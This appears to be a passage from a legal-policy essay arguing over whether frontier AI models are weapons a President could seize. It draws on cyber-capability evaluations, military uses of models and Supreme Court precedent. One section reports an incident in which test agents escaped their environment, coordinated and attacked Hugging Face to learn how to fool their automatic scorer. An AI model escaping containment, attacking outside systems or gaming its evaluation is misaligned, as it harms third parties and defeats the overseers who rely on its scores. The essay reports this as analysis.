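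According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On a separate set of expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

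The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones. It had no one watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. They concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it was inside, but they could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

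The results soon improved. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

The Institute also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the two new models then did substantially better than the trend predicted. It is hard to tell how much better, because they solve nearly all of the longest tasks in the set. The tasks are narrow and self-contained, so a model that does well on them might still do badly against a defended network.

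Vinson's dissent in the steel case could support the takeover of a single developer only if no rival's model could do the same job. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first score within weeks, so it would be hard to argue that only Anthropic could supply this particular ability.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, made a stronger claim, rating the company's own GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its internal safety framework. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

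OpenAI based the rating on automated tests and expert judgment. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have been trained on some of that material, OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led work, it also got past the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

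Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, was more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63 percent in the easiest class and none in the hardest. Irregular thought that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets."

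That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a rating that requires success against hardened systems. The two companies may mean different levels of protection by "hardened", and each tested its own set of targets. The "Critical" rating is also OpenAI's judgment of its own product. A developer has some interest in appearing to have built something powerful, but the rating also had a downside for OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

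### The break-in at Hugging Face

The tests leave open whether models can do harm outside a controlled setting, but an accident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that they can. OpenAI was testing an unreleased prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol on very hard problems in exploiting software flaws. The models were running as agents, working through many steps with software tools, without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products. They escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

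*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated it and identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. According to METR and Redwood, the agents had already found a way to produce answers without properly solving the problems, and they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

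This episode is good evidence that frontier models can break into a real company's systems, and supporters of the weapon view can fairly cite it. It fits the idea of a weapon less well, because people normally aim weapons. Nobody aimed these agents at Hugging Face, and their maker did not know what they were doing. The episode looks more like an industrial accident, such as a leak from a chemical plant.

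A defender of presidential control could reply that a company unable to contain such a model should not be trusted to keep it. That is a serious argument for some kind of government control, but it applies equally to a private laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, and it does not explain why the President could take control without a statute.

### What else an attacker needs

To attack anything, a frontier model needs a great deal of computing power, software that lets it take actions, and a route to a target with a weakness it can exploit. In the British tests, the researchers supplied the route. In July, OpenAI supplied the computing power and the tools, and the agents found a way out. Someone who had the weights of a powerful model, with the safeguards removed, and a data center to run them on would have most of what a computer attack requires, so for such attacks the model is closer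 to a finished weapon than to a raw material.

Biology is different because people still need to turn knowledge into skilled laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted practical laboratory tasks related to work with viruses over several weeks. Some could use AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of the other group, so there was no significant benefit on the trial's main measure. The AI group had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant either.

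The trial suggests that an argument based on computer attacks doesn't automatically apply to biological weapons, where equipment and practice still limited what the novices could do. It doesn't prove that models are harmless in biology. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the models dated from mid-2025, well before Mythos Preview or Astra.

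### Reported military use in 2026

American forces have used frontier models in real operations, according to press reports. In a January 2026 raid that the Brennan Center mentions, they captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with some help from Claude. The fullest reporting is about the war in Iran and the Maven Smart System, a software platform that Palantir makes for the military.

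Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which relies on the Washington Post and the Guardian, Claude was running inside Maven, and the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* counts more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. It also cites critics who blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and unnecessary civilian casualties.

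These figures cover Maven or the whole campaign, and do not show how much Claude contributed. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* points out that the American military first tried to use AI for this kind of work nearly a decade ago, and that the Chinese, Russian, Ukrainian and British armed forces now use it for targeting too. The scale and pace of its use in Iran, however, seem new.

Claude helped decide where to send the missiles and bombs that did the damage, so its role was closer to an intelligence analyst's than to a bomb's. The Munitions List covers guidance software as well as warheads, but only guidance software made for missiles. A missile is useless without a target, but commanders also depend on weather forecasts and commercial satellite images to choose targets, and nobody calls these weapons.

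Another reported use is closer to that of a weapon. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for future offensive operations. If those reports are right, the agency was using a frontier model for part of the work of an attack.

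Much of the military's use is far more ordinary. MPost's *US War Department Partners With SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, And Other AI Firms*, which relays an announcement from the Department of War, reports that more than 1.3 million personnel had used the department's internal AI platform over five months for administrative and analytical tasks. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that the Pentagon had approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work. Like any large organization, an army has to write reports and track supplies, and software that does this is not a weapon just because an army uses it.

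### One model for both purposes

OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical. The company considers the model able to attack well-protected systems and also sells it for everyday work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed."

OpenAI separates the two mainly by controlling who can do what. It trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, runs filters that look for abuse, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around these restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve attempts on Astra still got through this layer of protection. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

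These measures distinguish between users but leave the ability in the model's weights. Removing it would probably make the model worse at programming, and would also deprive defenders of a useful tool for finding flaws in their own systems before attackers do. The AI Security Institute calls AI's cyber abilities "dual use" for this reason.

Supporters of presidential control could argue that if nobody can remove the weapon from the model, whoever commands the weapon must command the whole model. But this makes their claim much larger, because an officer who takes charge of Astra, unlike one who takes charge of a missile, also controls a program that lawyers, students and software companies are using. The harder it is to separate the military capability, the more civilian activity comes under military command.

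Military use is easier to separate from civilian use once a model reaches the armed forces. Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* describes May 2026 agreements to bring these firms' AI systems, and later Oracle's, into the Pentagon's classified networks. According to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, Nvidia is contributing a family of open models, whose inner workings a customer can inspect and change for a particular defense purpose. The military can therefore contract for its own version of a model, or adapt an open one, without giving the developer orders about anything else.

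It can also change suppliers. After its contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon set about replacing Claude, and by September, Vincent reported, it was close to moving all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October. The change may not have been easy, and the replacements may not have been as good. But in 1952 the government complained that nearly all the country's steel production would stop at once, which would have left customers with no other mill to buy from.

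### Who uses the models and who pays

Ordinary people and businesses account for nearly all measurable use of frontier models. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that about 700 million people were using OpenAI's chatbot every week by July 2025. More than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to work, and only about 4 percent concerned programming. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and the data came from consumer accounts, which leaves out military contracts and most business customers. Still, the 1.3 million military users over five months are very few compared with 700 million users in a week.

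Businesses also use the technology widely, though less than the publicity might suggest. About 18 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau around the end of 2025 that they used AI in some part of their business. That figure covers any kind of AI, so the share using frontier models must be somewhat lower. Anthropic, which depends more on business customers than OpenAI does, said in September 2025 that it had over 300,000 of them.

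In July 2025 the Pentagon made an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. That is about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026 (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year), which was over $47 billion.

This estimate is rough. It overstates the military share by counting the full $200 million, which was a ceiling and not a payment, but it also leaves out any money Anthropic earned from intelligence agencies or from military contractors such as Palantir. The share also depends heavily on the date. In August 2025 Anthropic's annualized revenue was only about $5 billion, so the same agreement would have come to about 2 percent. The military share fell by roughly nine-tenths in under a year because commercial sales grew so fast, while Anthropic's models became much better at attacking computers.

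In 1952, the officials' sworn estimates of the steel industry's military share ranged from roughly 15 percent to more than 20 percent. That is something like 70 to 100 times Anthropic's share, though the steel figures are in tons and Anthropic's is in dollars. If military use were enough to make an industry part of the war machine, the steel companies would have fit that description much better than an AI developer does, and they still won their case.

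### The comparison with uranium

People who think of AI as a weapon would say that a model should be judged by the most dangerous thing it can do, and that this arithmetic about average use tells us little about that. They usually compare AI to uranium. Most mined uranium goes to power stations, yet governments guard enriched uranium closely because a small amount of it could destroy a city.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They compare advanced AI with nuclear technology and want governments to track the most advanced AI chips much as they track nuclear material. They also want model weights protected from theft to keep them from terrorists. But they warn against a secret American crash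 program to build superintelligence, because they expect rival countries would feel threatened and might sabotage it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would be running the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd to leave something as dangerous as the atomic bomb to a startup. He expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government and the companies, rather than literal nationalization.

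The view has supporters on the right and the left. Maginnis (2026), a retired Army officer, invokes the Manhattan Project in *Pentagon’s AI battle will help decide who controls our most powerful military*, a Fox News opinion piece, and argues that the government should own its "core military algorithms" instead of leasing them. He objects to a private company having a veto over how the country defends itself. Ackerman (2026) writes from the left in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that a few rich men hold "a weapon of mass destruction" and that the public should seize it without paying them.

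Maginnis and Ackerman use stronger language than some of their evidence supports. Maginnis reports that AI guidance can raise the accuracy of drone strikes from 10–20 percent to as much as 70–80 percent, but software that steers a drone is a specialized product. It has much more in common with the missile-guidance software already on the Munitions List than with Claude or ChatGPT. Ackerman's case is as much about jobs and the power of technology companies as about weapons, and those worries would remain even if the models could not attack anything.

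Their proposals also differ a good deal from the claim that the President already commands the developers. Maginnis wants the government to build and own sensitive military systems, and expects private industry to keep innovating. He also wants Congress to limit domestic surveillance. Ackerman wants the government to take over the companies, but he would use the Defense Production Act, which is a statute. The United States came to control uranium through Congress, so a person who believes that AI is as dangerous as uranium can still think that the President needs Congress to control it.

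The comparison with uranium is imperfect. Reactor fuel normally needs much less enrichment than a bomb, and inspectors can measure the level. Nobody has found an equivalent measurement that separates safe models from dangerous ones. The Biden administration's export rule relied on the amount of computing used in training, which is only a rough guide to a model's ability. Uranium is also of little use in protecting a city against a bomb, whereas a model that finds software flaws can help repair them.

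Frontier models are harder to keep out of other hands than enriched uranium, which a careful government can keep to itself for decades. Model weights are files that can be copied, and other companies are building similar models. In tests during 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months. The gap was narrower in later tests, though the Institute did not know whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A President who took over one American developer might therefore have sole control of a given ability for less than a year.

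Someone who favors control could reply that a few months' lead matters a great deal in an attack on computer networks. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, agrees that small advantages compound quickly in cyberwarfare, but he thinks a takeover would destroy the lead it was meant to capture. He spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, and he argues that a lab's position depends on a small number of researchers who can leave, and that a seized model would fall behind the frontier within a quarter. This is speculation, which he presents as a thought experiment, but it exposes a gap in the comparison with uranium, since seized uranium remains useful without the people who enriched it.

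Another argument for state control rests on the developers' own caution. The Cairo Review essay argues that a company which withholds a model as too dangerous has conceded that some abilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That seems right, but drug companies and aircraft makers also hold back products that might kill people, and their caution is a reason to regulate them as makers of dangerous goods. The essay expects the leading American labs to stay privately owned under growing government oversight, with a formal takeover only as a crisis option.

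### The comparison with electricity and steel

The opposing camp compares AI to technologies used throughout the economy. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon. Armies have used both in almost everything they do. But the engine powered delivery vans as well as tanks and bombers, and no one treated every engine factory as part of the army.

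Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions take a long time to adapt. They doubt that governments could keep powerful models from spreading, since the knowledge needed to build them is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They would focus on protecting the targets of attacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they favor improving email filters and computer security over relying on making the model safe.

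In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer describes AI as the latest in a long line of information technologies to provoke calls for central control. He argues that government ownership, whether complete or through shares in the companies, would damage competition, innovation and free speech, and he prefers general regulation or broad taxes. These arguments mostly concern whether government control would be wise. They do not answer the constitutional claim, because a President may have the power to make a terrible decision. Thierer's description of AI as an information technology is more relevant to that claim, because it groups AI developers with publishers and telephone companies rather than arms makers.

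Unlike electricity, frontier models can carry out attacks themselves. A power company sells current, and somebody else has to build the machine that uses it. Mythos Preview carried out a 32-step attack after a person told it what to do, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. I think this is the best argument for treating frontier models as weapons, and the comparison with electricity doesn't fully answer it.

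Defenders of the civilian view can reply that skilled people also plan and carry out attacks on networks, and that security firms employ them to do so with their clients' permission. Such a firm could do serious damage if it turned criminal, but it is still a civilian business, subject to criminal law and any rules Congress makes for it. The ability to attack, even independently, therefore doesn't by itself make its owner part of the armed forces.

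Steel is the more useful comparison for the constitutional question, because the Court has ruled on it. The same mills supplied tank makers and car makers. jhallard sees similarities between a steel mill and a frontier lab, because both need enormous amounts of capital and energy and turn raw material into something the rest of the economy relies on. The main difference, in jhallard's account, is that steelmaking follows a known recipe and frontier research does not. This makes a lab harder to run from outside, but it doesn't affect whether the product is a weapon.

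People who consider frontier models weapons would also argue that steel has to pass through a factory before it can hurt anyone, while a model with tools and access can do harm at once. That is largely true of computer attacks, and it is a fair reason to call a model more weapon-like than steel. The argument applies less well to the war in Iran, where carrying out the model's suggestions still required aircraft, missiles and crews, and it hardly applies to the biology trial.

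Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told senators that Anthropic's terms were like "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at", Financial Express reported. This is an understandable complaint from a military customer, and the comparison supports the military's freedom to use what it has bought. But it also leaves the manufacturer in private hands. Boeing builds airliners too, and the Air Force gets its warplanes by ordering and paying for them.

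A frontier model could become much more like a warplane if a developer trained it specifically for attack, kept it from the public and sold it only to the government. Mythos Preview came closest to this in 2026, because Anthropic withheld it from general release. But Anthropic gave it to selected technology firms and organizations responsible for critical software so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems.

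## Where military command ends and Congress's power over arms begins

Even if a court accepted that a frontier model is a weapon, the President would still have to explain why commanding the nation's weapons lets him command a company that makes one. He commands every missile the Air Force owns, but the Air Force owns them because Congress voted the money and an official signed a contract. Neither has happened for a model that a company trained at its own expense and keeps on its own servers.

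### The military powers of Congress

Article I, section 8 gives Congress many more military powers than the Commander-in-Chief Clause gives the President. Congress declares war, raises and supports armies, provides and maintains a navy, and makes rules for governing and regulating the forces. It can fund the army for no more than two years at a time, so a President who wants to keep an army has to ask Congress for more money.

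Article I, Section 8 covers weapons and the places that make them more directly than anything in Article II. It lets Congress provide for "organizing, arming, and disciplining" the militia and legislate for the sites the government buys for forts, magazines (stores of ammunition), arsenals and dockyards. Congress's lawmaking power therefore extends even to the arsenals and dockyards where the government made its own weapons.

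The Framers also knew about privately owned weapons. In the eighteenth century, governments at war licensed the owners of armed merchant ships to attack enemy shipping. The licenses were called letters of marque, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to grant them. Such a ship is perhaps the nearest equivalent of the time to a company's AI model that can break into foreign networks. The comparison isn't exact, because the shipowners volunteered. But it would be odd if the President needed Congress to let a willing owner fight, yet could take an unwilling owner's ship on his own authority.

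A takeover might also cover a developer's staff, which makes Congress's power to raise armies relevant. Every federal military draft has rested on an act of Congress. If the President needs a statute to draft soldiers, he probably also needs one to order software engineers to keep working.

### What the title first meant

Alexander Hamilton wanted a strong executive, and he wrote *The Federalist* No. 69 (1788) to convince New Yorkers that the President would not be a king. He described the Commander in Chief's authority as the "supreme command and direction" of the forces, the job of a "first General and admiral". The British king could also declare war and raise and regulate fleets and armies, powers that Hamilton said the new Constitution would give to the legislature.

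In *The Federalist* No. 23, Hamilton argued that the federal government's powers for the common defense should have no limits, because nobody can foresee every danger. Supporters of broad presidential power can also quote this argument, but Hamilton was defending the powers of the government as a whole. He included raising armies and equipping fleets among them, which he assigned to the legislature in No. 69.

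*Little v. Barreme* (1804) arose from an undeclared naval war with France. Congress had authorized the navy to stop American ships sailing to French ports, and President John Adams's administration told its captains to stop ships coming from those ports as well. Captain George Little seized the *Flying Fish* as she sailed from a French port. Chief Justice John Marshall thought that Adams might have had the power to order such seizures if Congress had passed no law. But Congress had specified which ships the navy could take, so the President's instructions could not make this seizure legal, and Little had to pay damages. Justice Clark relied on the case in the steel case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), and wrote that he knew of no later holding to the contrary.

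Both sides can use *Little*. Marshall's remark about a silent Congress is early support for some inherent presidential power. But chasing ships during hostilities is about as central to military command as an act can be, and a statute still bound the captain who did it.

Ten years later, in *Brown v. United States* (1814), the Court considered whether the executive could confiscate British-owned pine timber that was in Massachusetts when the War of 1812 began. Marshall held that the declaration of war was not enough and that confiscation required a further act of Congress. Justice Joseph Story dissented, arguing that a declaration of war lets the President use all the customary means of waging it. Story's view would help a President seize enemy property at home, but an American AI company's property does not belong to an enemy.

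*Fleming v. Page* (1850) was about customs duties on goods from Tampico, a Mexican port that American troops had occupied. Chief Justice Roger Taney rejected the importers' argument that the conquest had made Tampico American and the goods duty-free. He wrote that the Commander in Chief directs the forces "placed by law at his command" and may use them to defeat the enemy, but that his duty and power are "purely military", so his conquest of a port could not change the reach of American law. The phrase "placed by law" is a problem for the weapon argument, since no law has put a private company's model at the President's command.

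The early cases allowed one exception. In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), an army officer in the Mexican War had forced a trader to bring his wagons with the troops, and the trader lost his goods. Taney accepted that an officer may take private property when the danger is immediate and there is no time for the civil authorities to act. The officer had faced no such danger, so he was personally liable. This rule could cover a soldier who seizes a hard drive as enemy troops enter the building, but it does not support taking over a company and running it for months.

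### Jackson on military supply

Justice Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General, called the title of Commander in Chief "cryptic" and acknowledged that its limits were unclear. He agreed that it was more than an honor and that it put the armed forces under presidential command. But he rejected the idea that it let a President do "anything, anywhere, that can be done with an army or navy."

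Jackson found it "sinister and alarming" that sending troops to Korea might entitle Truman to seize the means of supplying them. He wrote that a President's conduct of foreign affairs is largely uncontrolled and often even unknown. If sending troops abroad increased his power at home, a President could expand that power whenever he liked. The weapon argument has a similar problem, because the executive branch runs its own classified tests of what models can do. If a finding that a model is a weapon gave the President control of its developer, his own officials would be deciding how much power he had.

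Jackson then assumed for the sake of argument that the country was at war in fact, and asked whether that let the Commander in Chief seize industries he thought necessary to supply the army. He italicized the words "support" and "provide" from Article I, and concluded that Congress has the main responsibility for military supply. Congress could even take over war production as a government enterprise, but if it chose to rely on private companies, the President could not override that choice. Jackson wrote that the Constitution did not seem to make the Commander in Chief of the army and navy also commander "of the country, its industries and its inhabitants."

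He supported this with the Third Amendment, which forbids the government to house soldiers in private homes in wartime except as the law prescribes. Commanders have taken over houses for their troops throughout history, and the need can be urgent, yet an American President needs Congress's permission to do it. The amendment does not apply directly to data centers, but it does show that the people who wrote it did not think military necessity alone gave the President that power.

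Jackson's example of the militia is even more relevant to weapons. He explained that the Framers thought of the militia as the republic's "military weapon" and let Congress decide when the government could call it out. So the President could command even the main weapon of the day only after Congress had provided for its use.

Jackson gave a modern example in a footnote. In 1940 Roosevelt wanted to transfer old destroyers and some new patrol boats to Britain. Jackson, then Attorney General, advised him that Congress had authorized the transfer of the destroyers if they were not essential to American defense. Congress had forbidden the release of the patrol boats, so Roosevelt kept them. All of these vessels were weapons that belonged to the navy or were being built for it. If Congress can control what the President does with the navy's own warships, a claim to control a private company's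 product because it is a weapon looks weak.

### "Instruments of national force"

One passage in Jackson's opinion does help the President. Jackson did not want the steel case to shrink the Commander in Chief's proper role. He would allow "the widest latitude of interpretation" for the President's exclusive function "to command the instruments of national force", at least when the President turns them against the outside world for the country's security. He would not allow that latitude when the President turns them inward because of a lawful dispute between industry and labor.

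A government lawyer could make a good argument from this that Jackson would have treated a government takeover of frontier AI more generously than the steel seizure. The lawyer would say that frontier models are instruments of national force because they can attack foreign computer networks, and that the President wants them for use against foreign enemies. Jackson's reason for refusing latitude in 1952 would not apply, because the President is not trying to settle a strike or set wages.

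Truman wanted the steel for use against a foreign enemy, but Jackson still regarded the seizure as an inward use of power because the order was directed at American companies and took control of their property. An order to an AI developer in San Francisco would also be an inward use of power, even if the model's eventual target was in Beijing.

The word "instruments" also helps less than it seems to, because Jackson was writing about commanding the nation's forces, which already belong to the nation. If the military has bought a model and runs it on its own computers, the President's decision about how to use it in an operation is command of an instrument, and courts would probably give him a great deal of room. But ordering a private company to hand over a model or train a new one is a way of acquiring an instrument, and Article I gives that job to Congress.

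Jackson's sentence about turning inward mentions only labor disputes, so a supporter could fairly argue that it leaves other domestic orders open. But he went on to write, without limiting the point to labor, that he did not believe military command allows the taking of people or property just because they are "important or even essential" to the armed forces, unless a law backs it. The reasoning he rejected is almost exactly the weapon argument.

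A harder, intermediate case would arise if the military were using a model on the developer's servers during an attack and the developer threatened to switch it off. An order to keep the service running until the attack ended would look much more like command in the field, and *Mitchell v. Harmony* might support it for a few hours. The order would still not give the President control over what the company does afterward.

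### The case for a broad command power

Defenders of presidential power can cite serious legal authorities. In April 1861, after Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter, Lincoln ordered a blockade of Southern ports while Congress was out of session. The navy captured ships and cargoes, and the owners sued. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Court ruled for the government by five votes to four. Justice Robert Grier wrote that when an enemy makes war on the United States, the President must resist "without waiting for any special legislative authority." The President was to decide whether the attack was serious enough to count as war, and the courts would accept his decision.

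The Prize Cases are the best precedent for a President who takes private property for military reasons without a statute. A President could argue that a foreign power was already attacking American networks with a powerful AI model, that he had to respond at once, and that the best defense was a model in private hands. Justice Grier's rule of deference, from the majority opinion, would then make it hard for a court to second-guess him about the danger.

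But the owners in the *Prize Cases* had either tried to run the blockade or lived in enemy territory, and the law of war has long allowed a navy to capture such property at sea. Grier did not suggest that Lincoln could have taken over a shipyard in Boston. He also pointed to older statutes that let the President use the armed forces against an insurrection, and to Congress's approval of Lincoln's orders that summer.

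Justice Brett Kavanaugh collected more examples in his dissent in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a case about emergency tariffs. President Polk imposed duties at Mexican ports during the war of the 1840s, Lincoln charged a fee for permission to trade with Confederate areas, and McKinley collected duties in the occupied Philippines. The Court later accepted all three as lawful, but it found that an act of Congress had authorized Lincoln's fee. The other two show that a wartime President can control a good deal of commerce on his own authority. Like the blockade, all three concerned trade with an enemy or business in a place American forces had occupied.

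In the steel case, Justice Burton left open whether a President could lawfully order a seizure as a military command to "a mobilized nation waging, or imminently threatened with, total war." He noted that the government had not defended Truman's seizure on that ground. A President facing that kind of war would have a much better argument than Truman had for taking control of steel mills or software.

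The law professor John Yoo has developed the broadest modern theory of the President's war powers. In *The Continuation of Politics by Other Means* (1996), he argued that the Framers expected Presidents to start wars without a declaration from Congress. As a Justice Department lawyer after the September 2001 attacks, he advised that no statute could limit the President's decisions about how much force to use against terrorists, or when and how to use it. He and his colleague Robert Delahunty also advised that the President could use the military against terrorists inside the United States. The department told officials in 2008 not to rely on that opinion.

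Yoo has also addressed the steel case, which he reads as a ruling about labor disputes, a matter for Congress, and not about military strategy. This is close to the fourth premise of the weapon argument. But his distinction protects decisions about strategy and tactics, and he would have to stretch it a long way to count managing a software company as a military tactic.

Yoo's own theory also depends on Congress keeping control of supply. In his 1996 article, he answers the worry that a President could start any war he liked by pointing out that Congress can refuse to fund the war or provide the forces. If the President could both start wars and take the weapons he wanted from private companies, that check would be much weaker, and Congress would have very little control over war. So a person can accept Yoo's view of who may start a war and still reject a presidential power to seize arms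 makers.

### Replies from *Hamdan* and from history

The strongest judicial reply to the idea of an exclusive presidential war power is footnote 23 of *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006). Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's driver, was facing trial before a military commission that President George W. Bush had set up, and the Court ruled that the commission broke rules Congress had made for military trials. In the footnote, Justice John Paul Stevens cited Jackson's concurrence and wrote that, whether or not the President could create such commissions on his own, he could not disregard limits that Congress, properly using its own war powers, had placed on his powers.

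Stevens added that the government had not argued otherwise, so the Court did not have to address the opposing case, which makes the footnote a little less secure than a fully argued ruling. But *Hamdan* concerned the trial of an enemy captured in war, which is much closer to a military commander's work than running an AI company is. If Congress can bind the President there, it can presumably bind him in his dealings with private manufacturers.

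In *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (2008), David Barron and Martin Lederman, law professors who had worked in the Justice Department, examined how often Presidents had claimed a right to ignore statutes about the conduct of war. They found surprisingly little support for such a right at the founding, and few Presidents before the Korean War who had acted on one. Even in major wars, Presidents usually accepted that Congress could regulate what they did, or argued that the statutes allowed their actions. Barron and Lederman did accept that the President has a small core of exclusive power, under which Congress cannot give command of the forces to an officer he does not control.

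Barron and Lederman's evidence has limits. Presidents may have obeyed statutes because it was politically convenient, without believing that they had to. Congress also wrote few detailed rules about military operations in the early republic, so Presidents had fewer occasions to clash with it. But anyone who says that the President has always had exclusive control over military matters needs examples, and Barron and Lederman found few.

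This scholarly dispute is mostly about whether Congress can restrict how the President fights a war. The weapon argument depends first on whether running a private arms maker is part of military command at all, and that question would remain open even if Yoo were entirely right and Barron and Lederman were wrong.

### Secrets and model weights

A government lawyer might also rely on the President's control of secrets. Thomas Egan worked at a navy base for Trident submarines in Washington State and lost his job when the navy denied him a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Court held that a federal employment board could not review the reasons for the denial. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the President's authority to classify national security information and control who sees it comes mainly from his role as Commander in Chief and "exists quite apart from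 any explicit congressional grant."

The President has inherent power to classify information, and model weights are just information. The argument would be that the weights of a model able to attack foreign networks are as sensitive as any weapon design, so the President may classify them. Only people with a clearance could then handle them. The developer would have to dismiss or reassign much of its staff and stop offering the model to the public, and the government would control the weights without formally seizing anything.

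The classification rules do not reach that far. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify information only if it is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government. How a set of weights fares under that rule depends on where it came from:

- If a company trained the model with its own money and for its own customers, the government does not own the weights, and the company did not produce them for the government.
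- If the Pentagon paid the company to train a special version for military use, the company produced that version for the government, so officials could classify it.
- If the military took an ordinary commercial model and trained it further on secret intelligence, officials could classify the resulting copy. The public version would stay as it was.
- If government testers found that a public model could break a particular military system, they could classify their report. The finding would be secret, but the weights would still belong to the developer.

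The first of these cases could plausibly fall under the order only through the word "control." Officials could say that the government controls a model because it regulates the model's export, or because the developer gave testers early access. But the order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information, and no agency originates the weights of a commercial model. The government could get control by taking the weights, but it would need some other authority to take them, because it could classify them only afterward.

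A President could delete the order's requirement of ownership or control, since the order is his own rule and not a statute. He would then have to defend the change under *Egan*, and the facts of that case would help him little because Egan worked for the navy and the secrets he might have seen were the navy's. Blackmun also wrote that courts hold back in these matters unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise, which suggests that Congress can limit the President's power.

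Congress has passed laws when the government wanted to keep private information secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret even if the government has no stake in the invention, and the inventor can ask for compensation. Congress also set a special secrecy rule for atomic energy. These statutes would have been largely unnecessary if the President could already classify whatever a private citizen discovered.

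Even a valid classification order would control only who may see something, which does not amount to command of the company. It would not require anyone to build the next model, and a developer that disliked the restrictions could stop work on the classified one.

### Jackson's categories since 1952

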